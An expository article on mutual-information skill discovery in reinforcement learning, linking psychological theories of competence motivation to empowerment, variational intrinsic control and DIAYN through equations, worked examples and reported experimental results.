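# Mutual-information skill discovery and competence motivation in machines

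## Competence motivation, mutual information and empowerment

Mutual-information skill discovery is a family of methods for training artificial agents without a task. The agent has a set of skills, each a way of behaving selected by a code z, and it earns reward when an observer that sees only the outcome can identify which skill was running. Ten skills score well if they end in recognisably different places and score nothing if they all end in the same corner. In practice the observer is a second learned model, and its success approximates mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication.

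Researchers who build such agents often describe them using terms from human and animal motivation, such as "drives", "curiosity" and "intrinsic motivation". Whether this is justified depends on what psychologists meant by those terms. The mutual-information reward most resembles competence motivation, which is the motive to exercise and extend one's ability to deal with one's surroundings, apart from any other reward for doing so.

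### White's effectance

In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull traced motivation to four bodily needs: food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain. In his theory, a need produces a state of arousal, called a drive, and behaviour that lowers the arousal becomes a habit. Objects that regularly accompany food can also become rewarding, but this effect fades unless the pairing is repeated.

Exploration and play did not fit drive-reduction theory. *A History of Human Motivation Theories* (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019) describes several experiments that the theory struggled to explain. In 1930 Nissen saw rats cross an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar part of a maze, which should have raised their arousal rather than lowered it. Butler's rhesus monkeys learned discrimination problems when the only reward was a chance to look around. Montgomery's rats had no unmet drives, yet they preferred exploring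 a maze to going back to the nest. Harlow's monkeys worked for the chance to handle new objects, and kept doing so for a long time. Nearly all of these experiments involved novelty. Harlow was the first scientist to use the phrase "intrinsic motivation", and the title of his 1950 report included both "learning" and "satiation", so researchers were already asking when such interest runs out at about the time the term appeared.

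Drive theorists tried to explain exploration in three ways. One explanation was that novelty causes anxiety and exploring relieves it, but frightened animals explore less, and animals that meet new things usually look excited. Another was that exploration became rewarding because it had led to food, but animals explore soon after birth, before they could have learned that association. The third approach was to propose new drives for exploring, looking, manipulating and avoiding boredom. Ryan and colleagues object that these have no bodily deficit behind them and that acting on them need not reduce anything, so they are not drives in Hull's sense.

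In *Motivation reconsidered*, Robert White (1959) argued that some behaviour comes from innate psychological tendencies, and he grouped one set of them under the heading of competence. He called the motive effectance and described it as satisfaction in producing effects and developing one's capacities, seen in curiosity, play and exploration. Such activity, he wrote, "satisfies an intrinsic need to deal with the environment". He kept the word "competence" for the capacity itself, which any motive may have helped to build. White was opposing Hull, but the Harvard Department of Psychology's *Robert Winthrop White* also contrasts his view of competence as a fundamental human drive with the emphasis on sex and aggression in the psychoanalysis of the time.

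The animal experiments are good evidence for White's claim that exploration is not a form of drive reduction, but they do not establish his claim that animals seek competence. Butler's monkeys worked for a view, and seeing something has no effect on it. Harlow's monkeys come closer to supporting the second claim because they handled objects. In most animals, curiosity about the world and pleasure in acting on it usually go together, but they are much easier to separate in a machine.

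Self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from the 1980s onwards, turned effectance into a need. Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, name White as their most direct predecessor and list three innate psychological needs: competence, autonomy (acting of one's own volition) and relatedness (belonging with others). By a need they mean a nutriment, something a person must have in order to grow and stay well. The test for one is whether people do well when conditions satisfy it and badly when conditions thwart it. People therefore don't usually act with the aim of satisfying their need for competence. By this account, children play because the game interests them, not in order to feel competent, but their interest depends on not feeling helpless at it.

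### Policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a number, called the reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. This does not require the agent to represent the reward, let alone want it.

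Usually an engineer writes the reward or the environment supplies it, as with points in a game. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a standard agent learns only from these external rewards, which are scarce or absent in many environments. They instead put the source of reward inside the agent's own decision-making system, in a component that computes it from the agent's experience. An intrinsic reward might be the agent's prediction error, how much new data changed its beliefs, or a measure of its control over the environment.

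Harlow and White used "intrinsic" for activity that an animal finds rewarding in itself, as opposed to activity that serves hunger or thirst. In reinforcement learning, the word means that the reward is generated inside the agent. Mohamed and Rezende thus list hunger with boredom and curiosity as examples of internal drives, although White wanted to distinguish his proposed motive, effectance, from hunger. Calling a reward intrinsic is therefore little evidence that it resembles effectance, which has to be judged from the reward's formula.

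### Entropy and mutual information

Let S be the outcome of some behaviour, with probability p(s) of each possible value s. The entropy of S measures how uncertain someone is who has not looked yet:

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\,\log_2 p(s)$$

Four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. Now let Z be the thing the agent chose, an action or a skill. The conditional entropy H(S|Z) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains, on average, for someone who knows the choice. Mutual information is the difference that this knowledge makes:

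$$I(Z;S) = H(S) - H(S\mid Z) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid S)$$

The two forms are always equal, but they describe the objective differently. In the first, the agent scores well by reaching many different outcomes overall (high H(S)) while each skill leads to a predictable outcome (low H(S|Z)). In the second, it scores well by using many skills about equally often (high H(Z)) while making each skill easy to identify from its outcome (low H(Z|S)). A designer can therefore train a model either to predict outcomes from skills or to infer skills from outcomes, though the results can differ when the models are imperfect.

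Take an agent with four actions that it uses equally often, so that H(Z) is 2 bits throughout.

| What the four actions do | Uncertainty about the outcome | Left over when the action is known | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead reliably to four different outcomes | 2 bits | 0 | 2 bits |
| Lead to one of four outcomes at random, whichever action it is | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 |
| All lead to the same outcome | 0 | 0 | 0 |
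| Each reach their own outcome 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time | 2 bits | 1.36 bits | 0.64 bits |

The agent has no control in the second row, where outcomes are fully varied, or in the third, where they are perfectly reliable. Control requires both variety and reliability. In the second form of the equation, the two failures are the same, because in both cases the outcome reveals nothing about the action. Noise reduces the total quickly. In the last row, an agent that succeeds seven times in ten keeps less than a third of its 2 bits.

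Mutual information also cannot exceed H(Z), so four skills can never yield more than 2 bits, however far apart their outcomes are. If the observer can tell the outcomes apart without error, four slightly different finger positions yield as much mutual information as four different cities.

### Empowerment

The mutual information between an agent's actions and their outcomes depends partly on how often the agent chooses each action. Suppose it has four actions, of which three always lead to outcome A and the fourth always leads to B. If it chooses all four equally often, the mutual information is 0.81 bits, because B occurs only a quarter of the time. If it chooses the fourth action half the time, the mutual information is 1 bit, and if it never chooses that action, it is 0, although the agent's abilities and the world are the same in all three cases.

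In 2005 three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, removed this dependence with a standard device from communication theory. An engineer who wants to rate a telephone line, and not the people who happen to talk on it, looks for the pattern of use that would get the most information through. The result is the line's channel capacity. Klyubin and his co-authors treat the agent as the sender, its next n actions as the message, and its own sensors n steps later as the receiver. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

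$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n_t;\,S_{t+n})$$

Here A is the sequence of n actions starting at time t, S is the sensor reading afterwards, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions on the action sequences. Mutual information is symmetric, so on its own it cannot distinguish an agent whose actions determine what it sees from one whose surroundings determine what it does. Maximizing it gives the channel capacity, which assumes that the sender is free to send anything, and Klyubin and colleagues rely on this assumption to give the measure a causal direction.

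Empowerment includes only effects that the agent can perceive. A neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive any result, directly or indirectly, the neuron adds nothing to your empowerment. The effects do not have to be useful. In one illustration, an animal lives in total darkness. If it cannot make light, selection for empowerment favours losing the eyes whenever keeping them has any disadvantage. If it can produce a flash that it can see, selection favours keeping both the eyes and the flash, whether or not flashing helps the animal.

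In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv calculated empowerment for an agent on an infinite grid. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and its sensor registers its position. Everything is deterministic, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach: 5 cells after one step (2.32 bits), 13 after two and 61 after five (5.93 bits). An immovable box puts a few cells out of reach, which lowers five-step empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can end in the same cell with the box in different places. If the sensor does not register the pushable box, five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, because the agent can still move the box but cannot perceive that it has.

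Klyubin and colleagues offer empowerment as a general guide for an agent with nothing more specific to go on: "everything else being equal, keep your options open," where an option is an outcome still available. Their examples are a player's mobility in Othello, a chimpanzee's status, and money. They also note that empowerment measures what an agent could do in principle, which may differ from what it actually does. This gap between potential and effective empowerment becomes important once the agent has to learn its skills.

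### Making it learnable

For about ten years, empowerment was mostly limited to small environments, because the usual algorithm for computing channel capacity, Blahut-Arimoto, works through every action sequence and every state. Five actions over a horizon of five steps give only 3,125 sequences, but the number of states can be far too large to enumerate. A black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2^400 possible values.

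Mohamed and Rezende, then at Google DeepMind, replaced the enumeration with a guess. They start from the second form of mutual information, applied to a sequence of actions a that takes the agent from state s to state s′. The difficult term is H(a|s′,s), the uncertainty about which actions the agent took, given where it started and where it ended. To compute it exactly one needs the true probabilities of the actions given the two states. Mohamed and Rezende train a neural network q, the decoder, to estimate them. An observer who works from wrong probabilities is, on average, at least as surprised by the truth as one who works from the right ones, and this gives a variational lower bound:

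$$I(a;s'\mid s) \;\geq\; H(a\mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(a\mid s',s)\big]$$

Apart from sampling error, a bad decoder can only underestimate how much control the agent has. The error shrinks as the decoder improves, and it disappears when q matches the true probabilities. Nobody has to know the rules of the environment, because the agent tries action sequences, records where they lead, and averages over these trials.

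Training alternates between two steps. First, the decoder learns from recent experience, by ordinary supervised learning, to recover the actions from the start and end states. Then the distribution over action sequences shifts towards those that the decoder can recover, with a limit on its entropy, without which the optimization can diverge. Another network learns to estimate the empowerment of any state directly. To act, the agent takes the step that leads to the highest expected empowerment. It uses the action sequences only to measure how much control a state offers and does not follow them when it acts.

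To check the bound, Mohamed and Rezende compared it with exact empowerment values in rooms of at most 400 states, while their own system saw only pixels. Both sets of empowerment maps peaked in the middle of a room, at the centre of a cross and near the doors between two rooms. In the two-room case, the correlation was 1.00 and the R² was 0.90. This suggests that the estimates are somewhat off in value but rank places almost perfectly, which is what matters for choosing where to go.

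The more striking results come from settings where things move. With a key and a locked door, empowerment was highest around the key, and then near the door once the agent had collected the key. In a maze filling with lava, the agent built a wall that kept the lava out. In a simulated chase, it learned to escape a predator. It received no reward for opening doors or staying alive. States in which every action has the same outcome have low empowerment, and being caught or touching lava sent the agent back to a new start whatever it had been doing. There were no exact empowerment values to compare these results with, and the agent looked only five steps ahead, so the demonstrations show that the method produces sensible behaviour in small scenes but give little evidence of how it would perform in large ones.

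These agents estimate how much control each place offers and tend to go where there is more, but they have no skills in the sense of policies that they can call on again. Skill discovery replaces the action sequence with a skill code and rewards the agent for behaviour that the decoder can recognise.

For any such agent, we can ask what exactly the training rewards and what a motive for mastery would require beyond that. Answering the first question means specifying which two variables' mutual information is rewarded, how it is approximated, and whose description of the outcome is used. White's concept of effectance included both producing effects and developing capacities. A reward for distinguishable outcomes seems to capture the production of effects. Whether it captures the development of capacities is much less clear, because four skills that reliably reach four different places receive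 the same 2 bits on the thousandth repetition as on the first.

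## How variational intrinsic control learns what an agent can reach

Mohamed and Rezende's agents used action sequences to measure control but never followed them. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) trained agents that can follow the skills they use to measure control. Each agent learns a set of skills, and its reward rises with the number of different states those skills can reliably reach. The paper calls each skill an "option", which is a policy with a rule for when to stop.

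From each starting state s_0, the agent draws a skill's code z from a distribution p(z|s_0), which it can also learn. The policy π(a|s,z) then picks each action based on the current state s and the code, until a stop action ends the run in a final state, s_f. The code may be a number from 1 to n, a string of n binary digits (which allows 2^n skills), or a vector of real numbers, in which case nearby codes should come to produce similar behaviour.

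Variational intrinsic control distinguishes skills only by where a run ends, so two skills that take different routes to the same cell count as one. There are far fewer end states than action sequences, which is partly why Gregor and colleagues think an agent can feasibly learn as many skills as it can find, instead of a handful suited to one task.

### From mutual information to a reward

The objective is the mutual information between the skill and the final state, given the start:

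$$I(z;s_f\mid s_0) = H(z\mid s_0) - H(z\mid s_0,s_f)$$

Written this way, the objective does not require the overall probability of each final state, summed over every skill, which is hard to obtain. It requires p(z|s_0,s_f), the probability that skill z was running given where the run began and ended, and a discriminator q can learn to estimate that from examples. With q in place of p, the equation becomes

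$$I(z;s_f\mid s_0) = H(z\mid s_0) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z\mid s_0,s_f)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\big]$$

The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the true probabilities and is never negative, so leaving it out gives a variational lower bound like Mohamed and Rezende's. Since H(z|s_0) is just the average of −log p(z|s_0), the bound is the average over many runs of a single number:

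$$r = \log q(z\mid s_0,s_f) - \log p(z\mid s_0)$$

The agent receives this reward once, at the end of the run. Roughly, 1/p is the number of skills the agent chooses among, and 1/q is the number that could equally well have produced this ending. Dividing the first number by the second gives the number of groups of skills that do different things, and r is the logarithm of that number.

Gregor and colleagues illustrate the idea with three skills. Skill 1 always leads to state 1, while skills 2 and 3 both always lead to state 2, so the agent really has two things it can do. The formula gives these rewards, in bits, if the discriminator is exact:

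| How often the agent picks skills 1, 2 and 3 | Reward for skill 1 | Reward for skill 2 or 3 | Average (mutual information) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.585 | 0.585 | 0.918 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With equal sampling, skill 1 gives a higher reward than the average, so training makes the agent pick it more often. Once the agent picks skill 1 half the time, every skill gives a reward of 1 bit and training stops favoring any of them. It doesn't matter how the other half is divided between skills 2 and 3. A poor discriminator lowers the total. For example, one that assigned a probability of one third to each skill regardless of the ending would turn the 1 bit in the second row into −0.085.

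To get past 1 bit here, the agent has to change what a skill does, not just how often it picks each one. If it learned to end skill 3 in a third state, picking each skill equally often would yield 1.585 bits.

### Algorithm 1

Gregor and colleagues train the policy, the discriminator and the distribution over skills together. Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022), in *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, set out the loop line by line:

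1. In state s_0, draw a skill z from p(z|s_0).
2. Follow π(a|s,z) until it stops, in state s_f.
3. Adjust the discriminator so that it gives z a higher probability for this pair of states.
4. Compute the reward r.
5. Update the policy with any reinforcement learning algorithm, so that running z earns more.
6. Make z more likely from s_0 if r was high, less likely if it was low.
7. Take s_f as the next starting state and repeat.

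In step 6, "high" means higher than a running estimate of the reward from that start. Because the average reward is the bound on mutual information, this is also an estimate of empowerment at s_0, or more exactly of the control the agent's current skills achieve there. Step 6 is optional. A learned distribution can collapse onto a few skills, so the designer can instead keep p(z|s_0) fixed, as Gregor and colleagues do in their first experiment and later methods usually do.

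That first experiment uses a grid on which the agent can move in four directions or stay put. After each step, the environment pushes it in a random direction with probability 0.2. The agent has 30 equally likely skills, and each run ends with probability 0.05 per step, so runs last about 20 steps on average. The agent gets the highest possible reward, log 30 or 3.4 nats, if the discriminator is certain of the right skill. After training, Gregor and colleagues mapped the cells in which the discriminator would infer each skill. Despite the random pushes, each skill had its own small patch of the grid. The skills separated by position, without the agent being told to do this, because position was what its actions could change.

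### The moving reward and the unfamiliar state

Algorithm 1 worked with a simple linear model and a small number of skills, but failed when Gregor and colleagues substituted neural networks. They suspect the cause is the reward, which is noisy and changes as the discriminator learns. The discriminator in turn changes in response to the policy, so the policy's own learning alters the reward it is trained on. They got the algorithm to work by freezing the reward while training the policy, then freezing the policy while updating the reward. Even then, only some runs with a continuous space of codes succeeded.

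The other failure is poor exploration. A state the agent has never visited might be the end point of a new skill, so finding it should increase the agent's control. But the discriminator has not learned to associate that state with any skill, so it probably infers the wrong one and the reward is low. With 30 skills, the reward for ending in a familiar state can reach 3.4 nats. For an unfamiliar state, the reward is zero if the discriminator gives every skill equal probability, and −1.2 nats if it gives the correct skill a probability of 1%. Training therefore favours states the agent already knows. Gregor and colleagues write that the algorithm "seems to fail to push into new state regions", although it divides a familiar region among skills well.

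This is a defect in the learning process, since the objective itself favours the new region. Mutual information would rise if the policy and the discriminator changed together, with a skill moving to the new state and the discriminator recognising it there, but neither changes until the other does. Božić and colleagues add that the −log p(z|s_0) term should offset the penalty by rewarding variety, but it does so only if both models are already close to accurate, and they are not during training.

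### Algorithm 2

To get round these difficulties, Gregor and colleagues did away with the code. In their second algorithm, which they call intrinsic control with implicit options, the agent's actions take its place. A policy π^p chooses actions from what the agent has seen so far. A second network, π^q, receives the same history plus the final observation, and learns to predict which action the agent took at each step. The reward is the sum, over the whole run, of how much hindsight improves the prediction:

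$$r = \sum_t \big[\log \pi^q(a_t\mid \text{history}, x_f) - \log \pi^p(a_t\mid \text{history})\big]$$

Here x_f is the final observation, and the agent is rewarded for choices that can be inferred from it. Suppose the agent comes to a fork and turns left half the time. If the two paths lead to different rooms, x_f shows which way it turned, so π^q gives that action a probability of 1 and the turn earns 1 bit. If both paths lead to the same spot, π^q still gives the action a probability of 1/2 and the turn earns 0 bits.

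A code in Algorithm 1 gets its meaning from the policy, and that meaning can drift, whereas an action's meaning is fixed. The network π^q can learn to predict actions from any experience, including random wandering, because every run supplies a history, an ending and the actions in between. Gregor and colleagues therefore add a second kind of update, in which the agent deliberately explores and only π^q learns from the result. As a result, π^q may have learned how to reach a new place before π^p starts to favour going there.

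Gregor and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 25 by 25 grid divided into four rooms with narrow doors, this time without noise. An agent moving at random for 25 steps typically ends about five cells from its start and rarely finds a door. The trained agent went straight through the doors, and its end points covered the reachable cells almost evenly. Mutual information averaged 6.0 nats, equivalent to about 403 distinguishable end states. They did not run Algorithm 1 on the same grid, so it is unknown how much of this performance is due to the new design.

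In a simulated three-dimensional scene, where the agent saw only 40 by 40 colour images, runs of 12 steps reached 5.4 nats, or about 221 states. As implemented, both algorithms use the final observation rather than the underlying state, so those 221 states are distinguishable views, many of which an agent can reach by turning on the spot.

### Acting blind

Algorithm 2 still differs importantly from Mohamed and Rezende's method because its agent is closed-loop, meaning that it chooses each action after observing the current state. Their method uses open-loop sequences, in which the agent commits to a list of actions in advance and carries it out whatever happens. Gregor and colleagues argue that empowerment measured over open-loop sequences can be badly wrong in a noisy world, and they built a "dangerous" grid to demonstrate it.

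The grid is a narrow corridor that opens into a square, whose cells alternate in colour like a chessboard's. On one colour only the left and right actions are safe, and on the other only up and down. Any other action, including standing still, sends the agent to a corner, where it has only a small chance of escaping at each step. Safe moves sometimes fail and leave the agent where it was.

None of this is a serious obstacle for an agent that can see which colour it is on. But a fixed sequence has to alternate between horizontal and vertical moves, so after one failed move the rest no longer match the board. If one move in ten failed, a sequence of 20 moves would avoid the trap about 14% of the time. Gregor and colleagues calculated the exact empowerment of action sequences from one to six steps long. Inside the square, it was low and fell as the sequences got longer. It was highest in the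 corridor, so an agent seeking empowerment by this measure would stay there. Their agent, trained with Algorithm 1, learned skills that ended at different places in the square.

*Variational Intrinsic Control* also states that closed-loop empowerment grows quadratically with the length of the skill. The number of cells within reach does grow quadratically, but the mutual information grows only with the logarithm of that number. This doesn't affect the main point, which is that the open-loop calculation ranked the more controllable region as the less controllable one.

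A second comparison used Algorithm 2 on ordinary grids where the environment pushed the agent in a random direction after each step. For the open-loop version, Gregor and colleagues fed the network only the start and end states. The last two columns give the approximate number of states each agent could reliably reach.

| Grid | Cells per side | Steps | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
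| Open | 6 | 6 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| Open | 6 | 12 | 2.8 | 6.7 |
| Open | 10 | 10 | 3.7 | 12.6 |
| Open | 10 | 20 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Four rooms | 9 | 9 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| Four rooms | 15 | 15 | 3.3 | 19.0 |
| Four rooms | 25 | 25 | 4.7 | 45.9 |

The gap between the closed-loop and open-loop agents widens with distance, from a factor of about two on the smallest grid to nearly ten on the largest. The open-loop agent gains almost nothing from extra steps because each step adds noise it cannot correct. Noise also hurts the closed-loop agent. Without noise, the same four-room grid yielded 403 states.

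Later work on larger problems also suggests that feedback helps. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, trained a closed-loop method on simulated robots and found that Mohamed and Rezende's open-loop method left a four-legged robot largely stationary. The two methods differ in many ways besides feedback, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback as the grid experiments do.

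### Blocks, distractors and digits

On a 6 by 6 grid with three blocks that the agent can push one at a time, Algorithm 2 reached 7.1 nats, or about 1,200 distinguishable end states, in runs of 15 actions. The agent's position could contribute at most 3.6 nats because the grid has only 36 cells, so about half the total must come from where the blocks end up. In a typical run, the agent pushes one block down, walks round a second to push it up, pushes a third down and then moves to its own final position.

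Early in training, the agent learns that it can go to different places, and only later that it can move the blocks. The same formula rewards both, but walking is easier to discover by accident than deliberate pushing. This sequence outwardly resembles the growth of capacities that White had in mind.

Gregor and colleagues also tested whether the agent can distinguish changes it causes from changes it doesn't. They added two randomly moving distractors to the four-room grid. The agent could see them, but they could not affect it. Mutual information was the same with and without them. The reward depends on how well a discriminator can infer the agent's choices, and a distractor's position carries no information about those choices.

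The digit experiment is harder. The agent sees two handwritten digits side by side, drawn from MNIST's 60,000 images. Four of its actions raise or lower the first or second digit by one, wrapping round between 9 and 0, and a fifth leaves both unchanged. The environment then picks a random image of each resulting digit. There are 3.6 billion possible pairs of images but only 100 pairs of digits, and ten actions are just enough to get from any pair of digits to any other. The agent reached 4.6 nats, or 99.5 of the 100 digit pairs. It never saw a label, so it had to learn only from the differences its actions could produce that two differently written 3s are the same outcome and that a 3 and a 4 are not.

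The clutter in both tests has no effect on what the agent can do. Gregor and colleagues mention falling leaves and traffic as things beyond an agent's control, but an agent should treat them differently, because traffic affects where a pedestrian can go. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) formalize this distinction. They divide the state into features the agent can control, features it cannot control but which affect those it can, and features that do neither. They prove that at least one set of empowerment-maximizing skills ignores the third kind. Other optimal sets might still respond to it, and ruling them out requires assuming that the policies are as simple as possible. In practice the problem seems mild. When they added noise to three simulated environments and trained a later skill-discovery method, the trained discriminator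 was roughly a thousand times more sensitive to the relevant features than to the noise.

### Chance inside the implicit skill

Algorithm 2 has a complication of its own in noisy worlds, which Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, identified. With no code to define a skill, Kwon takes the skill to be the whole trajectory, the states as well as the actions. Its mutual information with the final state then has two terms for each step:

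$$\log\frac{p(a_t\mid \tau_t,s_f)}{p(a_t\mid \tau_t)} + \log\frac{p(s_{t+1}\mid \tau_t,a_t,s_f)}{p(s_{t+1}\mid \tau_t,a_t)}$$

Here τ_t is the history up to time t. Algorithm 2 rewards only the action term. In a deterministic world, omitting the second term changes nothing, because the next state is certain either way and the term is zero. But suppose an agent can reach a distant room only if a particular move succeeds, and the move succeeds 70% of the time. Given that the agent got there, the move certainly succeeded, so the second term is log(1/0.7), or about half a bit. Ten such moves add up to about 5 bits that the reward leaves out. The omission grows with the length of the trajectory, so it is largest for distant places.

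Kwon fixes this by learning the missing term. Two additional models predict the next state, one given the final state and one not, and the logarithm of the ratio of their predicted probabilities goes into the reward. One version requires knowing the number of states in advance. The other avoids this by blurring the states slightly and fitting a mixture of Gaussians. Both replace the lower bound with an estimate that may be too high or too low, though the error vanishes as the models become accurate. Both also remove Algorithm 2's advantage of not requiring the agent to model its environment.

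In deterministic test worlds, the original and both repaired versions reached the maximum, but in noisy ones the original fell short of it. The most informative test used a 15 by 15 grid with 35 rooms, where each move fails 30% of the time and entering a room ends the run. The original algorithm never learned to reach the far rooms, while the Gaussian version reached all of them. When Kwon added a reward of 100 for one room and 1 for any other, the original went to the nearest room, while the repaired agent learned the best policy.

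Whether "bias" is the right word depends on what the agent should get credit for. A trajectory determines its own final state, so Kwon's quantity reduces to the entropy of the final state, which is how Kwon measures it. An agent that is equally likely to end up in any of four places, whatever it does, would score 2 bits despite having no control. On the digit images, the score would be about 22 nats instead of 4.6, because it would include random variation between images of the same digit. The original reward counts only what the actions contribute, which is closer to empowerment as Klyubin and his co-authors defined it. The 35-room result still counts against the original as a training method, because the agent could have reached those rooms but did not learn to.

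### Control after learning

Gregor and colleagues see two uses for such skills, one of which is preparing for a later task. They let agents practise in a 15 by 15 four-room grid, then placed a reward in one cell, multiplied it by 30 and added it to the agents' own reward. Agents that had practised collected the new reward much sooner than an agent trained on it from scratch. The test used one small grid and one reward location, and they present it as a proof of principle.

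The other use is to guide an agent towards states from which it can do a lot. Training skills raises effective empowerment, as *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) points out, but a separate policy has to look for better starting points. Gregor and colleagues write that the agent should aim for the states where it expects to have the most control "*after* learning", rather than those where its present abilities give it the most control.

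Neither algorithm does this. Each estimates empowerment by averaging recent rewards, so the estimate reflects the skills the agent has now. To follow the advice, an agent would need to forecast its own improvement, and the reward includes no such forecast. A beginner at a piano has many sounds within reach but very little control over them, so the estimated empowerment there would be low. The penalty on unfamiliar states is the same problem on a smaller scale, since a state can give low reward only because the agent hasn't yet learned what it can do there.

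## How DIAYN rewards skills that can be told apart

Two years after *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) used the same kind of skill code and discriminator in *Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN) to train simulated robots, one of which has a state of 111 numbers. In DIAYN, the agent learns skills without any task so that it can later learn a task faster.

DIAYN's design is based on three ideas. First, a skill should determine which states the agent visits. Second, an observer should identify the skill from states rather than actions, because an outside observer can't see an action that changes nothing. For example, someone watching a robot arm grip a cup can't tell how hard it is gripping if the cup doesn't move. Third, each skill should act as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable, which should make the skills more distinct from one another.

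### From the objective to a reward at every step

Let Z be the skill, S a state from anywhere in the run, and A the agent's action in that state. DIAYN maximizes

$$\mathcal{F} = I(S;Z) + H(A\mid S) - I(A;Z\mid S)$$

The first term rewards skills that lead to different states. (One sentence of the paper has I(A;Z) here, a misprint.) The second rewards varied actions, counting all the skills together. The third penalizes actions that give away the skill to someone who already knows the state. Writing out both mutual informations gives

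$$\mathcal{F} = \big[H(Z) - H(Z\mid S)\big] + H(A\mid S) - \big[H(A\mid S) - H(A\mid S,Z)\big]$$

$$\phantom{\mathcal{F}} = H(Z) - H(Z\mid S) + H(A\mid S,Z)$$

DIAYN rewards an agent for using many skills equally often, making each skill easy to infer from any state it visits, and acting randomly within each skill. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, rewrites the terms for the first two goals as H(S) − H(S|Z), which is high when the skills together visit many states but each skill visits few. Random actions tend to scatter a skill over more states, which can make it harder to infer, so a skill can act randomly and stay easy to infer only if it has a region to itself.

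As in variational intrinsic control, a learned discriminator q supplies a variational lower bound. The reward at each step is

$$r = \log q(z\mid s) - \log p(z)$$

This reward covers only the mutual information. Eysenbach and colleagues account for the entropy of the actions by using soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes a policy's entropy along with its reward. They give the entropy a weight of 0.1.

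Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a skill z, with equal probability for each of the N skills.
2. Follow the policy π(a|s,z) with that skill for the whole episode, up to 1,000 steps.
3. Compute r for the states along the way.
4. Update the policy to increase the total of reward and entropy.
5. Update the discriminator so that it gives the skill that was running a higher probability in those states.

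*Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) describes a version of this loop that adds a task reward. This version stores past steps in a buffer and recomputes their rewards with the current discriminator whenever the agent learns from them. This partly addresses the problem of the changing reward, because the agent doesn't learn from an older discriminator's scores.

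The policy and the discriminator also share an objective, in that improving either raises the same bound. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) describes them as playing a cooperative game. Eysenbach and colleagues credit this for DIAYN's stability compared with methods that train two models against each other. They have no proof that training converges with neural networks, but their results changed little between random seeds.

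### Recognition at every state

DIAYN's discriminator receives one state at a time, without the start state, and the agent gets a reward at every step. An agent that runs for 1,000 steps therefore gets 1,000 rewards to learn from, whereas variational intrinsic control would give it one for the whole run.

This also changes which behaviours count as different. Gregor and colleagues counted two routes to the same cell as one skill. Under DIAYN they can be two, but both earn less reward at the shared ending, where the discriminator can't identify which skill is running. Belikov gives the example of a robot that could get a spoon into a mug by picking up the spoon or by scooping it up with the mug. A designer might want both methods, but DIAYN discourages the second skill from ending where the first does.

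Skills can still overlap in some states, because the agent maximizes its total reward over the whole episode. Eysenbach and colleagues started an agent in a narrow hallway that opened into a large room. The skills overlapped in the hallway, where the discriminator had trouble telling them apart, and separated once they reached the room.

### A fixed distribution over skills

In Gregor and colleagues' three-skill example, letting the agent learn how often to use each skill raised the mutual information. Eysenbach and colleagues argue that this is harmful during training, because if the agent favours skills that are already distinctive, only those get more practice. They call this the Matthew effect, after sociologist Robert Merton's 1968 paper on how rewards accumulate in science.

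With the policy and discriminator held fixed, the best skill distribution p(z) is proportional to the exponential of each skill's average log q(z|s). A skill that the discriminator always recognises with probability 0.9 is then nine times as likely to be chosen as one it always recognises with probability 0.1. The weaker skill gets a ninth as much practice, so it falls further behind.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the effect of learning the skill distribution by training 50 skills with a fixed distribution and with a learned one. They measured the effective number of skills, which is the exponential of the entropy H(Z) and equals 50 when the agent uses all 50 equally. When the agent learned the distribution, this number fell by about a factor of ten, to around five, in three simulated environments. They label the learned version "VIC", for variational intrinsic control, but it is DIAYN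 with only the distribution changed, and its discriminator still sees every state. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of learning the distribution, but it doesn't test the complete method that Gregor and colleagues published.

The two groups were optimizing for different things. Concentrating practice on the skills that already work gives the best measure of an agent's current control. Spreading practice evenly gives a worse measure but keeps the weak skills in training. However, DIAYN picks skills at random, without estimating which would benefit most.

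### The ceiling on the reward

With 50 skills, −log p(z) is log 50, or 3.91 nats. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, use the same number of skills and the same formula to model the behaviour of fruit flies. The reward for one step depends on the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill:

| Probability of the correct skill | Reward in nats |
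|---|---|
| 1 | 3.91 |
| 0.9 | 3.81 |
| 0.5 | 3.22 |
| 0.1 | 1.61 |
| 0.02 (chance) | 0 |
| 0.001 | −3.00 |

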